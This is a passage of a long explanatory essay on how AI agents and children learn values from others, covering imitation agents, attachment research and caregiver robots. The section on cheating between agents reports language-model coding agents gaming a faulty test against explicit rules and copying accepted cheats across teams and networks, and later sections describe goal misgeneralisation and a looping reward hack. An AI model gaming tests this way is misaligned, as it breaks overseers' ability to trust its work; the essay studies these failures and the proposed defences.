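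The team wanted an agent that would keep learning from others, so they made the worlds harder whenever CT was high and easier whenever it fell too low. This technique, automatic domain randomisation, kept the final agent's CT roughly between 0.75 and 0.85 during training, so the agent never reached the independent fourth phase.

### Which ingredients the agent needed

*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the work, gives the clearest account of what happened when the team left an ingredient out. The team trained each reduced agent ten times in worlds with five spheres. Without the attention loss, the agent scored 0 on average and learned nothing useful from the expert, even though the expert was often there. Agents without a memory also scored 0. Agents trained without an expert scored 0 too, and learned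 to avoid the spheres. Agents trained without expert dropout learned to follow the expert faster, but could not continue after it left.

This is good evidence that a small built-in bias towards other agents can make social learning possible where reward alone fails, but it comes from a single family of tasks. Bhoopchand and colleagues think the attention loss might be unnecessary in a simpler world, where the expert is easier to notice, or with a more powerful learning algorithm.

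The finished agent also learned from a person. The team recorded one of its members walking the correct routes and replayed the recordings in worlds the agent had not trained on. In empty worlds, the agent's CT reached 0.85 with four spheres and was lower with five.

The team used a test from research on animal imitation to check that the agent was copying the expert and not just solving the task while the expert was present. The agent could walk each loop in either direction for the same reward, but the expert demonstrated only one direction. In 1,000 trials, the agent went in the expert's direction in every loop it completed.

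### When the expert is wrong

This fidelity is a problem when the demonstration is wrong. In another test, the bot walked an incorrect route for half the episode and then left. The agent followed it and continued on the incorrect route after the bot left. Expert dropout had trained the agent to remember the route it was shown, whether or not it was correct. An agent trained without dropout would probably have forgotten the incorrect route once the bot left, just as it forgot correct ones.

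Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, tested the agent with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a deliberately bad order. The agent kept following it and scored far below a player that moved at random. The agent received its own penalties as an input throughout, so it had the information it needed to stop.

Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The reward was correct, since the agent got it only for visiting spheres in the correct order. But the bot was always right in training, so "follow the bot" and "visit the spheres in the correct order" led to the same actions and the same reward whenever the bot was there. Training therefore did not favour the intended goal, and the agent had no chance to learn that it should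 stop following someone when doing so brings penalties.

A correct reward can fix only behaviour that occurs in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper, illustrates this with a game that rewards an agent only for collecting a coin. During training, reaching the coin nearly always coincided with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end.

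The agent's competence makes the failure worse. When Shah and colleagues flipped its view upside down, it got stuck in one place and incurred little penalty. With the anti-expert, it navigated skilfully and kept incurring penalties.

The Cultural General Intelligence Team discuss the problem in their section on safety. They find the behaviour unsurprising, since the agent had trained only with near-perfect experts. The agent could still learn and remember a route when up to 30% of the expert bot's movement was noise, although it had never trained with noisy bots. But a noisy bot still heads for the right spheres, and the agent had no experience of an expert that headed for the wrong ones.

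Keeping the agent dependent on the bot during training may be part of why it continued to follow an anti-expert. An agent in the fourth phase already tests orders against its rewards, so it might have abandoned an anti-expert sooner. If so, the training schedule that made the agent a good follower also held back its ability to test orders.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The sphere agent had to learn what was wrong from its rewards, but agents built on language models can read a rule. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how a bad example affects such agents, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 of them. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task properly.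 Breaking this rule to make the faulty test pass counted as cheating, a form of reward hacking.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each one. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

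Vaid next showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Nearly all of them copied it when the record marked it as accepted. When an extra line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

The agents may have treated acceptance as permission. They often mentioned acceptance in their written reasoning, but the stronger evidence is that it affected their behavior even when the code stayed the same. The cheat may also have shown them how to pass a test that no honest program could pass, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats. Both probably contributed. A written rule did not stop the agents from following others whose cheating had been accepted. This resembles the human tendency, which Heyes documents, to confuse what is common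 with what is right.

Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the other agents.

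It is less clear how long the habit lasts. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the next problem.

Models also differed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) also found that cheating can pass between agents and persist after the original cheater has left, but an earlier Claude model was among the most susceptible in its tests. So susceptibility isn't inevitable, but a model that resists in one setting may not resist in another.

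Honest agents could limit the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. After a teammate warned them about the faulty test and reminded them of the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the record carried no labels, compared with 82% when it marked the cheat as accepted. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted.

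### Judging whom to copy

An obvious remedy is to work out who is worth copying. Children do this through selective trust, and engineers have built more systematic versions. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that learns a task while estimating how skilled each demonstrator is in each situation, and filters out their weaker behaviour. It beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, including robot control and chess, by 7% on average. The resulting policy could outperform the best demonstrator.

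The method gets no labels for skill, so it must rely on patterns in the demonstrations. If nearly all the demonstrators make the same mistake, the method will probably treat it as skill. Small groups of demonstrators may also be hard to judge, and a household robot might have only two people to learn from. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which also works without such labels, found that its estimates of low-skilled demonstrators became less accurate as their number fell, although the learned behaviour held up well.

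A single rating for each teacher would also be too crude, because a person can be an excellent cook and a terrible driver. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) recommends that a robot find the best teacher for each outcome it is trying to achieve, as students go to different teachers for different subjects.

In *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026) describe a learner that uses its own rewards to help judge which agents to learn from. It chooses repeatedly among a fixed set of actions with uncertain payoffs. It can see other agents' choices but not the rewards they receive, and those agents may be experts, beginners, or agents with different goals. It judges each agent partly by how random its choices look and partly by how far they depart from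 what the learner has found through its own rewards. Mirzaei and colleagues proved that the method converges on the best policy, and in simulations it identified useful agents even when others were choosing at random.

The sphere agent failed to make this check. But the check works only because the learner's own rewards are correct. An agent that is still learning values has no correct rewards to check its caregiver against, so it could fail to notice a skilled teacher's bad values, as could a child relying on selective trust.

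An agent also has to decide when copying is worthwhile. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, studied this with a treasure hunt. Players needed to find out which of several wizards had an amulet. They could either explore or, for a smaller penalty, watch another player who already knew, but who might be after a different treasure. The paper's model infers the other player's goal, estimates how much that player's next moves will reveal, and watches only if this carries a lower overall penalty than exploring. Its predictions of how long people would watch on each map correlated strongly with the behavior of about 200 participants (r = 0.83). On one map, participants stopped watching after about four steps, once they could see that the other player was heading for a treasure that didn't require the amulet they were looking for.

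Simpler models that always watched, or assumed that the other player had the same goal, fitted people's behaviour poorly and spent more. Inferring goals would help the sphere agent detect that an anti-expert had a different goal. However, the participants knew that the other player was an expert, so the study does not show how people or machines should deal with an expert who is mistaken.

### Training with good and bad experts

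The Cultural General Intelligence Team suggest training the agent with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and some with different goals, so that it might learn when to follow and when to explore. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose following a good expert earns 10 points, following a bad one loses 10, and dropping a bad one after the first penalty and searching alone earns 3. If every expert is good, an agent that always follows and an agent that drops bad experts both average 10, so training favours neither. If one expert in five is bad, the agent that always follows averages 6 and the agent that drops bad experts averages 8.6, so training favours dropping them.

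The team offered this as a hypothesis, but similar changes have worked elsewhere. Shah and colleagues found that more varied training fixed the agents' failure in the coin game. In another of their games, agents trained on short episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, went on collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on longer episodes switched to collecting apples, as intended.

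This remedy requires designers to anticipate what will vary. An agent trained with random and hostile experts may still follow one who is right about everything except a single important matter. The remedy also requires a reward that exposes bad experts during training. The spheres task provides this automatically, but for human values somebody has to decide which demonstrators are behaving badly.

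Shah and colleagues also consider having the agent track every goal that fits its training and ask a person when those goals would lead to different actions. The sphere agent would track both "follow the bot" and "find the correct order", and would ask for help soon after the anti-expert led it into a penalty. Designers would then not have to foresee every kind of bad expert. But if the agent acts only when the same action serves every remaining goal, it may ask so often that it is of little use.

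### Learning alone

A learner could also protect itself by practising without the expert, though how much this helps depends on what it learned while the expert was there. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) simulated learners that searched a walled grid for rewards, ten times alongside an expert and then ten times alone. None tried to infer what the expert wanted or believed. Some favoured moves that brought them closer to the expert. Others added a bonus to the value of whatever move they saw the expert make in a given place.

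Both kinds of copying beat solo learning while the expert was present. After the expert left, learners that had followed it without building a map of the grid did worse than mapless learners that had never had an expert. Followers with a map kept improving and overtook the learners that had used the bonus. When the experimenters swapped two of the rewards, which made part of the expert's lesson out of date, all the learners with maps recovered.

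Their maps also came to resemble the expert's more closely than a solo learner's map did, because following the expert took them to the places that mattered. An agent can therefore gain a fairly rich understanding of the world from another agent without inferring what that agent thinks or wants. But the learners in the simulation learned where things are and what those things are worth to themselves, and they did not need to find out what the expert cared about.

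Independent learning also benefits a group, because someone has to make the discoveries that others copy. Cook (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, reports that reinforcement learners accumulated improvements over generations when their training balanced learning from others with learning on their own.

Language models do not yet strike this balance well by themselves. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) gave groups of ten agents a choice of 25 options with different average payoffs. In each round, an agent could look at what a peer had chosen and earned before choosing for itself, but thinking about whom to watch used up a limited budget of text. A simple hand-written algorithm earned more when it could watch its peers. None of the three small language models tested showed a clear gain over solo learners that used the same amount of text.

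The models copied good choices. For one of them, 93% of copied options were better than the best option the agent had found alone. But once agents could see a good option, they tried fewer others, and some thought for so long about whom to watch that they ran out of budget before choosing. Jha and colleagues then blocked copying in 15% of cases and made the agents try something new instead. One model's agents explored more as a result, but social learners still had no reliable advantage over solo learners under the same rule.

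In a further experiment, five agents wrote and revised instructions for themselves and could copy each other's. With one model, the five agents' final instructions nearly always descended from a single early revision, while agents learning alone kept almost five separate lines. Copying cut the cost of learning by about a third without a clear loss of accuracy. However, if that early revision had contained a bad habit that the scoring didn't penalise, all five agents could have inherited it and would have had no independently developed version to compare it with.

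## Attachment in infants and in robots

In psychology, attachment is an infant's tendency to stay close to a particular caregiver, especially when frightened, and to explore from there. If the toy dog's barking frightens the girl, she crawls to her father, even when the experimenter is nearer and smiling. DeepMind's sphere agent, by contrast, followed whichever bot was in front of it. Attachment matters for value learning because it narrows down whom the child learns from. Minsky's rule that only praise from an attachment figure changes a child's goals assumes that the child has found such a figure and that the figure deserves the role.

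### Bowlby's control system

John Bowlby borrowed his model of attachment from control engineering. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a chosen temperature and runs the heating until the two match. In Bowlby's theory, an infant compares her distance from her caregiver with the distance she can tolerate, which he called the set goal. If the caregiver is too far away, the infant cries, reaches, crawls or clings. She stops once the caregiver is close enough and goes back to what she was doing.

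The set goal can change from one moment to the next, unlike the setting on a thermostat. Pain, tiredness, darkness and strangers reduce the distance an infant will tolerate. Suppose the girl is content while her father is within five metres, and he is sitting three metres away when the dog barks. The distance she will tolerate drops to half a metre. Her father has not moved, but he is now two and a half metres too far away, so she sets off towards him.

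This system also supports exploration. *The Neurobiology of Infant Attachment-Trauma*, a 2022 review, credits Bowlby with observing that a child is more likely to explore an unfamiliar place if a parent is there. *Erratic Maternal Care Induces Avoidant-Like Attachment Deficits in a Mouse Model* describes the usual sequence, in which the infant's distress calls bring infant and caregiver together, which relieves the distress. After many repetitions, the caregiver becomes a secure base from which the infant can explore.

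Through experience, the child forms what Bowlby called an internal working model, her expectations about whether the caregiver will come when she calls. A girl whose father has nearly always come can let him leave the room without much fuss, while one whose father has come half the time may keep checking where he is. She learns how available he is this way, but she would need to learn much more to know what he thinks is right.

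### The Strange Situation

Mary Ainsworth, a psychologist who had worked with Bowlby, devised the standard test of attachment. A caregiver and a child of about one enter an unfamiliar room with toys in it. Over some twenty minutes, a stranger joins them, the caregiver leaves and returns, and then the caregiver leaves again, so that the child is briefly alone. The stranger comes back first, then the caregiver. Observers pay most attention to what the child does at the two reunions, and sort children into four patterns:

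- Secure children may cry at the separation, but they greet the caregiver, calm down and return to the toys.
- Avoidant children show little distress and ignore the caregiver or turn away at the reunion.
- Resistant children, also called ambivalent, are very upset, and afterwards seek contact while angrily pushing it away.
- Disorganised children have no consistent strategy. For example, a child may start towards the caregiver and freeze halfway.

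The avoidant and resistant patterns make some sense as settings of the same control system. A child whose calls rarely bring comfort has little reason to call, while one whose calls bring comfort unpredictably may do better by calling louder and for longer. Researchers have therefore looked for the origin of the patterns in how well the caregiver reads the child's signals (sensitivity) and how promptly the caregiver acts on them (responsiveness). In a 1997 meta-analysis, Marianne De Wolff and Marinus van IJzendoorn found a real but modest link between mothers' sensitivity and infants' security, with a correlation of 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between infants.

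### Children without a regular caregiver

Bucharest's institutions for young children typically had one caregiver for every twelve children, and in one of them a child might have 17 different caregivers in a week. In *Attachment in Institutionalized and Community Children in Romania* (2005), Zeanah, Smyke and colleagues ran the Strange Situation with 95 children aged 12 to 31 months from such institutions and 50 children who lived with their parents. Staff picked each institutional child's favourite caregiver for the test. The caregivers wore ordinary clothes so that the people scoring the videos could not tell which group a child came from.

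About 65% of the institutional children were classified as disorganised, compared with 22% of the others. These figures may make the institutions look better than they were, because the Strange Situation measures the quality of an attachment, not whether one exists. Zeanah and colleagues therefore added a scale from 1, for no attachment behaviour, to 5, for a fully organised pattern. They considered the standard categories forced for children with low ratings. Children who received better care within the institutions had better-formed attachments, and differences in cognitive level did not explain this.

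These comparisons cannot rule out that the institutions took in children who already had more problems. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, dealt with this by assigning children to foster care at random. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how the researchers recruited 136 children from six institutions, at an average age of 22 months, and drew names from a hat to decide who would go to a foster family and who would stay. They also followed 72 children who had never lived in an institution.

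At three and a half, 49% of the foster children were securely attached, compared with 18% of those assigned to stay in institutions and 65% of the children who had always lived in families. Children who moved to foster care before age two did better than those who moved later. At four and a half, the average IQ was 81 in the foster group, 73 in the group assigned to stay and 109 in the family group. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* pooled nearly twenty years of assessments, counting every child in the group to which they had been randomly assigned. Psychiatric News reports in *Quality Family Placement Has Dramatic Impact on Child Development, AJP Study Finds* that the foster children's higher IQs and lower rates of mental illness persisted throughout.

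A foster family provides conversation, toys and individual attention as well as someone to become attached to, so the Bucharest trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from attachment. It does show that an infant's attachment system needs a suitable environment to develop normally. Some institutional children seemed to have no attachment figure and were withdrawn. Others approached strangers as readily as people they knew. According to *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children*, withdrawal in the trial decreased when children's care improved, while indiscriminate friendliness decreased more slowly.

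A hospital robot that dealt with 17 nurses in a week and accepted them all as caregivers would have no particular person whose reactions should count for more. Children in the Bucharest institution were in a similar position, with 17 caregivers each. One unit there reduced the number to four, and its children showed fewer signs of both withdrawal and indiscriminate friendliness. The comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that a designer should limit the number of caregivers early on.

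### Attachment to a harmful caregiver

A regular caregiver is not necessarily a good one. In the 1950s, Harry Harlow took newborn rhesus monkeys from their mothers and gave them two dummies, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth. The infants spent most of the day clinging to the cloth dummy, even when only the wire one supplied milk. In an unfamiliar room they ran to the cloth dummy first and then explored the objects around them, so a piece of cloth could serve as a secure base. Harlow later built dummies that hurt the infants, for instance with blasts of compressed air. The infants held on, or came back when the blast was over.

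Opendak and Sullivan (2016), in *Unique neurobiology during the sensitive period for attachment produces distinctive infant trauma processing*, review similar results from chicks, dogs and rats. The rat experiments are the most informative because they show how the attachment forms. Newborn pups cannot see or hear, and find their mother by smell. They have to learn her odour, which changes with her diet. Regina Sullivan and her colleagues used this to test what a pup will accept as a mother:

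1. They exposed a pup less than ten days old to a new odour, such as peppermint.
2. While the pup could smell it, they gave the pup a moderately painful electric shock.
3. They later let the pup choose whether to approach the odour.

An adult rat would avoid an odour that had been paired with a shock, but the pups approached it. The odour could even replace their mother's in prompting them to attach to a nipple. The pups had felt the shock, since pups of this age try to escape painful things. But their low levels of corticosterone, a stress hormone, kept the amygdala from associating the odour with danger. A brainstem region called the locus coeruleus also released large amounts of noradrenaline, which made the odour attractive.

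From the tenth day to about the fifteenth, pups that receive the shocks alone learn to avoid the odour, while pups whose mother is present learn to approach it. *Preverbal trauma as a history-dependent response architecture* summarises evidence that the mother's presence has this effect by lowering the pup's corticosterone. If experimenters put the hormone back into the amygdala, the pup learns to avoid the odour even when she is there. *Infant Attachment and Social Modification of Stress Neurobiology* cites an experiment in which children likewise came to prefer a cue that preceded something unpleasant if their mother had been with them, and to avoid it if they had been alone.

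An animal with no alternative is usually better off with a bad caregiver than with none. A pup has good reason to approach a rough mother because she is its only source of milk and warmth. *A comparative evaluation of the role of olfaction in attachment* points out that even ordinary mothers handle pups roughly now and then. A pup that learned to avoid its mother after one painful incident would probably starve.

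When experimenters give a mother rat too little nesting material, she steps on her pups and drags them about. Opendak and Sullivan report that these pups still approach her, but that prolonged maltreatment raises their corticosterone early, after which they approach her odour less and attach to her nipples less. Pups that received the odour and shocks early in life later showed behaviour resembling depression, which stopped while the researchers inactivated the amygdala. The effects vary by species. The mouse pups in *Erratic Maternal Care* had erratic mothers and high corticosterone, but showed attachment problems in only some tests.

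A caregiver's treatment therefore mostly affects the kind of attachment an infant forms, and weakens the attachment only in severe cases. Infants do not compare caregivers and choose the best. If a designer copied this drive into a robot, the robot could become attached to an abusive owner, whose praise would then satisfy Minsky's rule. Attachment to an abusive mother can still help an infant rat, which would die without her, but a robot with a charger would not need its owner to survive.

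### Kismet

Researchers in developmental robotics try to have robots acquire abilities gradually, as children do, by acting in the world and interacting with people. One of the field's best-known early robots is Kismet, a mechanical head with large eyes, mobile ears and red lips, which Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT in the late 1990s. She and Brian Scassellati gave it three drives, for contact with people, play with toys and rest.

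The drives for people and toys each have a comfortable range. A simplified version of the rule is

D(t + 1) = D(t) + c − S(t)

where D is the level of the drive, c is a small constant and S is how much stimulation the robot is getting. If c is 1 and a person provides one unit of stimulation at each step, the drive stays where it is. If the person leaves for ten steps, it rises by 10, and the robot looks sad. If the person comes back and waves a toy in its face, providing four units a step, the drive falls by 30 over the next ten steps, and the robot looks annoyed or afraid.

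Most people play more when the robot looks sad and back off when it looks frightened, which brings the drive back into range. Breazeal and Scassellati recorded this loop while someone faced the robot or moved a toy such as a Slinky in front of it. Gentle movement kept the drive in range, and the robot looked interested or happy. Vigorous movement produced signs of distress, which faded when the person slowed down. If the person didn't slow down, the robot could close its eyes and "sleep" until its drives had reset.

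Kismet's control system therefore depended partly on the person. The robot could not move a toy to a better distance, but it could get a human to do so. The recordings show that this regulation worked, though Kismet did not learn during these sessions.

### Robots that call for help

Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero (2014), in *Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot*, connected a similar loop to learning. Their robot, a small humanoid called Nao, stood at a table of coloured cubes and balls and learned to recognise what its camera saw. It could step sideways between seven positions. One of its variables, arousal, rose when the scene was unfamiliar. Another, comfort, rose when the camera detected a face or someone patted the robot's head.

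At each step, about a third of a second long, the program updated arousal by one of two rules. With almost no comfort (0.1 or less), the new value was

(5 × old arousal + stimulation) / 6

where stimulation measured how badly the robot's two neural networks fitted the current view. With more comfort than that, it was

old arousal − 0.6 × comfort

The robot looked around for a human when its arousal was 0.6 or above, stayed put and learned when it was between 0.4 and 0.6, and moved on when it was below 0.4. For example, if arousal is 0.62 and a pat produces a comfort of 0.3, arousal falls to 0.44 and the robot goes back to studying the objects. A second step with the same comfort lowers arousal to 0.26, and the robot leaves. A person could thus keep the robot at a task with a little comfort or send it elsewhere with more.

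The experimenters compared two versions of the robot. In the "needy" version, comfort lost 30% of its value at each step after contact ended, and in the "independent" version it lost 5%. Starting from 0.5, comfort would fall below 0.1 after five steps (about a second and a half) in the needy version and after 32 steps (nearly ten seconds) in the independent one. Each version did ten runs with a few objects on the table and ten with many. A script acted as the caregiver and answered every call after one second.

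With few objects, the two versions moved along the table at about the same pace, but the needy robot called much more often. With many objects, the independent robot went through the setup twice in 140 seconds and the needy one took 170. Hiolle and colleagues conclude that the independent robot explored more and the needy one learned more. They base the claim about learning on how long the needy robot spent looking at new objects with its arousal falling. A separate test of how well each robot recognised the objects afterwards would have been stronger evidence.

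In a third experiment, the robot adjusted its own neediness. It estimated how responsive its caregiver was, raising the estimate when a call brought comfort and lowering it when a call did not. An experimenter answered every call for the first 150 seconds, and the robot became needier. The experimenter then ignored the next calls, and the robot became more independent. The estimate, a single number between 0 and 1, is a very small internal working model.

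The robot's adaptation resembles that of an avoidant child, who also asks for less after receiving less. But the robot asks for less because comfort lasts longer, so the more people ignored it, the longer a single pat would calm it. Comfort can instead have less effect on severely neglected children, and the withdrawn ones in institutions often respond little when someone offers it. The robot and the children therefore behave similarly for different reasons.

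Dean Petters built simulations, without a robot, to explain the attachment patterns seen in infants. As Hiolle and colleagues describe them, the simulated infant has two variables: anxiety, which rises in unfamiliar or unsafe situations, and warmth, which tracks pleasant contact with the carer. These set the strength of competing goals, such as exploring or approaching the carer, and the infant acts on the strongest. Petters fixed the carer's sensitivity, and in some versions the infant adapted to whether its past attempts had relieved its anxiety. Infants with different carers settled into distinct kinds of behaviour that appeared to match Ainsworth's categories. This shows that one mechanism could produce the patterns through different experiences, but not that children have that mechanism, since Petters designed the simulation with the patterns in mind.

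### A simulated infant with an inattentive caregiver

Unlike these studies, *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents* (Doyle, Shader and colleagues, 2023) measured how a caregiver's responsiveness affects what a learner understands about the world. It placed a simulated infant, which could turn, move and swing its arms, in a room with two balls and a scripted caregiver. If the infant pointed at the caregiver for long enough, the caregiver played hide and seek. If it pointed at the pink ball, the caregiver rolled that ball to it, and if it pointed at the green one, the caregiver threw that ball around the room.

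The infant was rewarded only for some form of curiosity, not for being near the caregiver or for playing. In one version, ten small networks predicted what would happen next, and the infant got more reward when their predictions disagreed. Over its training, this infant started a game in 87% of episodes, compared with 91% for an infant rewarded for novelty and 39% for one that acted at random. Curiosity could also go wrong. An infant rewarded whenever its predictions were bad spent much of its time knocking the pink ball between its own arms, because it never learned to predict where the ball would go.

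Doyle and colleagues then varied how often the caregiver responded. Before each episode, the program randomly set whether the caregiver would answer the infant's pointing at all. The chance that it would was 1%, 5%, 20%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and stayed the same throughout an infant's training. After training, they tested how well each infant predicted the movements of the balls, the caregiver and its own body, using episodes recorded with very responsive and very unresponsive caregivers.

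In the lively episodes, infants with more responsive caregivers predicted the balls and the caregiver better. In the quiet episodes they did slightly worse, but this loss was much smaller than the gain in the lively ones. Infants whose caregivers hardly ever responded mostly explored their own arms. An attentive caregiver evidently made more things happen for the infant to learn from. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three runs per setting and a single kind of curiosity.

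This result is evidence against the need for caregiver-directed drives, at least for getting a learner to interact with people. Curiosity was enough because the caregiver was the most interesting thing in the room. But it would stop being enough once the infant could predict everything the caregiver did, whereas a child stays interested in her father even after she has worked out his routine for hide and seek.

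### What the robots acquired

Developmental robotics has shown that a few simple variables can keep contact between a person and a robot at a level that suits both, and that a caregiver's behaviour affects what a robot explores. Experiments with the simulated infant also suggest that responsive care can improve a learner's model of the world. These results are useful, but they come from short sessions and simple settings.

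Kismet, the Nao and the simulated infants did not acquire norms or values from their caregivers in these experiments, and their control rules made this unlikely. The Nao registers comfort as a number that lowers its arousal. A pat produces the same number whether the robot has just put a cup down gently or smashed one, and the number affects how long the robot looks at cups but not how it treats them. To teach a value, the signal would have to depend on what the robot had done, as the output of a learned model of approval can.

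A fair test would give identical robots to two caregivers who cared about different things. One caregiver might be careful with books and careless with plants, and the other the reverse. After a few months, the experimenters would leave each robot alone with unfamiliar books and plants and see whether it treated them as its caregiver would. *From Language to Drives* does not test this, because its drives come from language models and not from a bond with a caregiver.

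The bond was also largely on the human side. The Nao could not tell one person from another, so anyone's face or touch could comfort it. When Hiolle and colleagues replaced the caregiver with a script that changed the variables for a face and a touch, the robot's program ran as it would have with a person. Yet in their earlier study with Aibo, a robot dog, people who did not know how it worked preferred the needy version and thought it more responsive. The two versions differed in how quickly comfort wore off.

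Sherry Turkle, working with Breazeal and Scassellati, introduced about sixty children to Kismet and to Cog, a humanoid robot from the same laboratory. When Kismet failed to respond, some children decided that it was ill, deaf or tired. Even after Scassellati showed some of them how Cog worked and let them control its movements, they went on treating it as a companion.

People's readiness to see a bond is useful because it gets them to spend time with a robot and show it things. It also makes their impressions poor evidence of what the robot has learned. Someone who feels that a robot is devoted to them may trust it with a toddler or a medicine cabinet, even though it only has a variable that falls when it sees a face. Experimenters could test for a real preference with a robot version of the Strange Situation, in which a stranger gives the same comfort as the usual caregiver. The Nao would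 fail because it would settle equally well with either. An engineer could use face recognition to make only the owner's face calm the robot. The robot would then have a particular caregiver, as a rat pup does, but it would be no better than the pup at telling whether that caregiver was a good one.

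## Approval as a reward and how it is internalised

After patting the toy dog, the girl looks back to see whether her father is pleased. She can learn more from his smile than the Nao could from a pat on the head, because his smile depends on what she has just done. If he smiles when she strokes the dog and frowns when she hits it, a drive to please him will make her gentler with the dog, at least while he is in the room.

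Learning from approval and disapproval is also safer and faster than learning from the consequences of one's actions. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* points out that a child who learned about poisonous mushrooms by eating them might die, and that a farmer with a bad technique may not find out until the harvest fails. The paper argues that early humans could have passed on norms through approval and disapproval, without inherited machinery devoted to norms, provided that teacher and learner wanted roughly the same things. This condition matters because a rival, unlike a parent, might have a reason to teach a farming method that fails.

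Psychologists disagree about whether infants are born liking approval. In *Defining Social Reward*, a review of 384 human and animal studies, Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues describe two views. Some researchers think people are biologically predisposed to enjoy happy faces and touch, while others think infants learn to value them because they lead to food and shelter. An engineer can write approval into the reward function without settling this question.

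### Behaviour that outlasts the praise

Approval stops when the person giving it leaves, but the behaviour it rewarded can continue. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an imaginary student, Allen, whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. Allen doesn't care for them at first. After he graduates, the mentor stops reading his work, but Allen goes on writing clearly because he now finds it satisfying. Ordinary reward learning predicts that a student who wrote clearly only for praise would stop when the praise did, just as an animal stops following a path to honey once the honey runs out.

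Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, propose that learners keep going because they have built a model of the caregiver's approval, which rewards them when the caregiver is absent. They call it an internalised social reward, or ISR. The learner tries to collect as much as it can of

U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

R_e is the reward from the environment, R_s is the caregiver's approval, and R_i is the approval that the internal model predicts. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when absent, so the learner always receives either real or predicted approval, never both.

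Rong and Kleiman-Weiner tested the idea on a simulated agent in a grid of five squares by five, with a green square and three obstacles in random places. The agent can turn on the spot for free, but each move forward costs 0.045. The caregiver gives 0.4 when the agent reaches the green square. The final move onto that square is therefore worth:

- −0.045 + 0.4 = 0.355 if the caregiver is present;
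- −0.045 if the caregiver is absent and the agent has no internal model;
- −0.045 + 0.4 = 0.355 if the caregiver is absent and the agent has an accurate internal model.

Approval, whether real or predicted, adds 0.4 to the agent's reward, and each move subtracts 0.045. Ignoring the small discount on later rewards, a trip of four moves earns 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22 with approval and loses 0.18 without it. Once the caregiver has gone, an agent with no internal model to predict approval therefore does best by staying where it is.

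The internal model is a neural network that predicts how much the caregiver would approve of an action in a given situation. It learns from the approval the agent received while the caregiver was present. Its task is easier than the policy's because it only has to evaluate one action at a time, while the policy has to find a whole sequence of actions that leads to the goal. The model may therefore still work in new surroundings where the policy fails, and the agent can then use the model to learn a better policy.

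### What the agent kept and what it lost

The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes of 20 steps each. The agent without an internal model soon stopped going to the green square, but the agent with one kept reaching it as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

In another experiment, the agents learned with one obstacle while the caregiver was present, then practised alone with five. Agents that learned from their internal model did better in the harder grids than agents that stopped learning when the caregiver left. They did about as well as agents that still received real approval, with no statistically significant difference over ten runs. The green square was the goal throughout, though, so the agents only had to find new routes to something they already valued. The experiment did not test whether they could predict what the caregiver would think of an unfamiliar goal, as a child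 must when she meets a temptation her parents never mentioned.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also taught an agent to help. A boulder blocked another player's way to the green square, and the caregiver gave approval only when that player got there. The agent learned to pick up the boulder and move it aside. It kept doing so in new grids after the caregiver had left, while an agent without an internal model stopped helping.

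The helpful agent valued seeing the other player on a green square. It had no representation of what that player wanted, so calling it kind would be misleading. If the other player had begun to prefer a blue square, the agent would have kept clearing the way to the green one.

The timing of the caregiver's approval also mattered. Most people would praise the helper as soon as it moved the boulder, since its part is then over. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that this agent would then have learned to value moving boulders as an end in itself. To avoid this mistake, it would need to distinguish approval of a means from approval of an end.

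The worst failure came when the internal model was trained on a twelfth of the usual data. After the caregiver left, the agent learned to go round in loops without reaching the green square. For example, if the model wrongly predicted approval of 0.25 for entering one corner, a circuit of four moves through that corner would incur a penalty of 0.18, leaving a net reward of 0.07 per lap. This is reward hacking, in which the agent scores well on a signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure.

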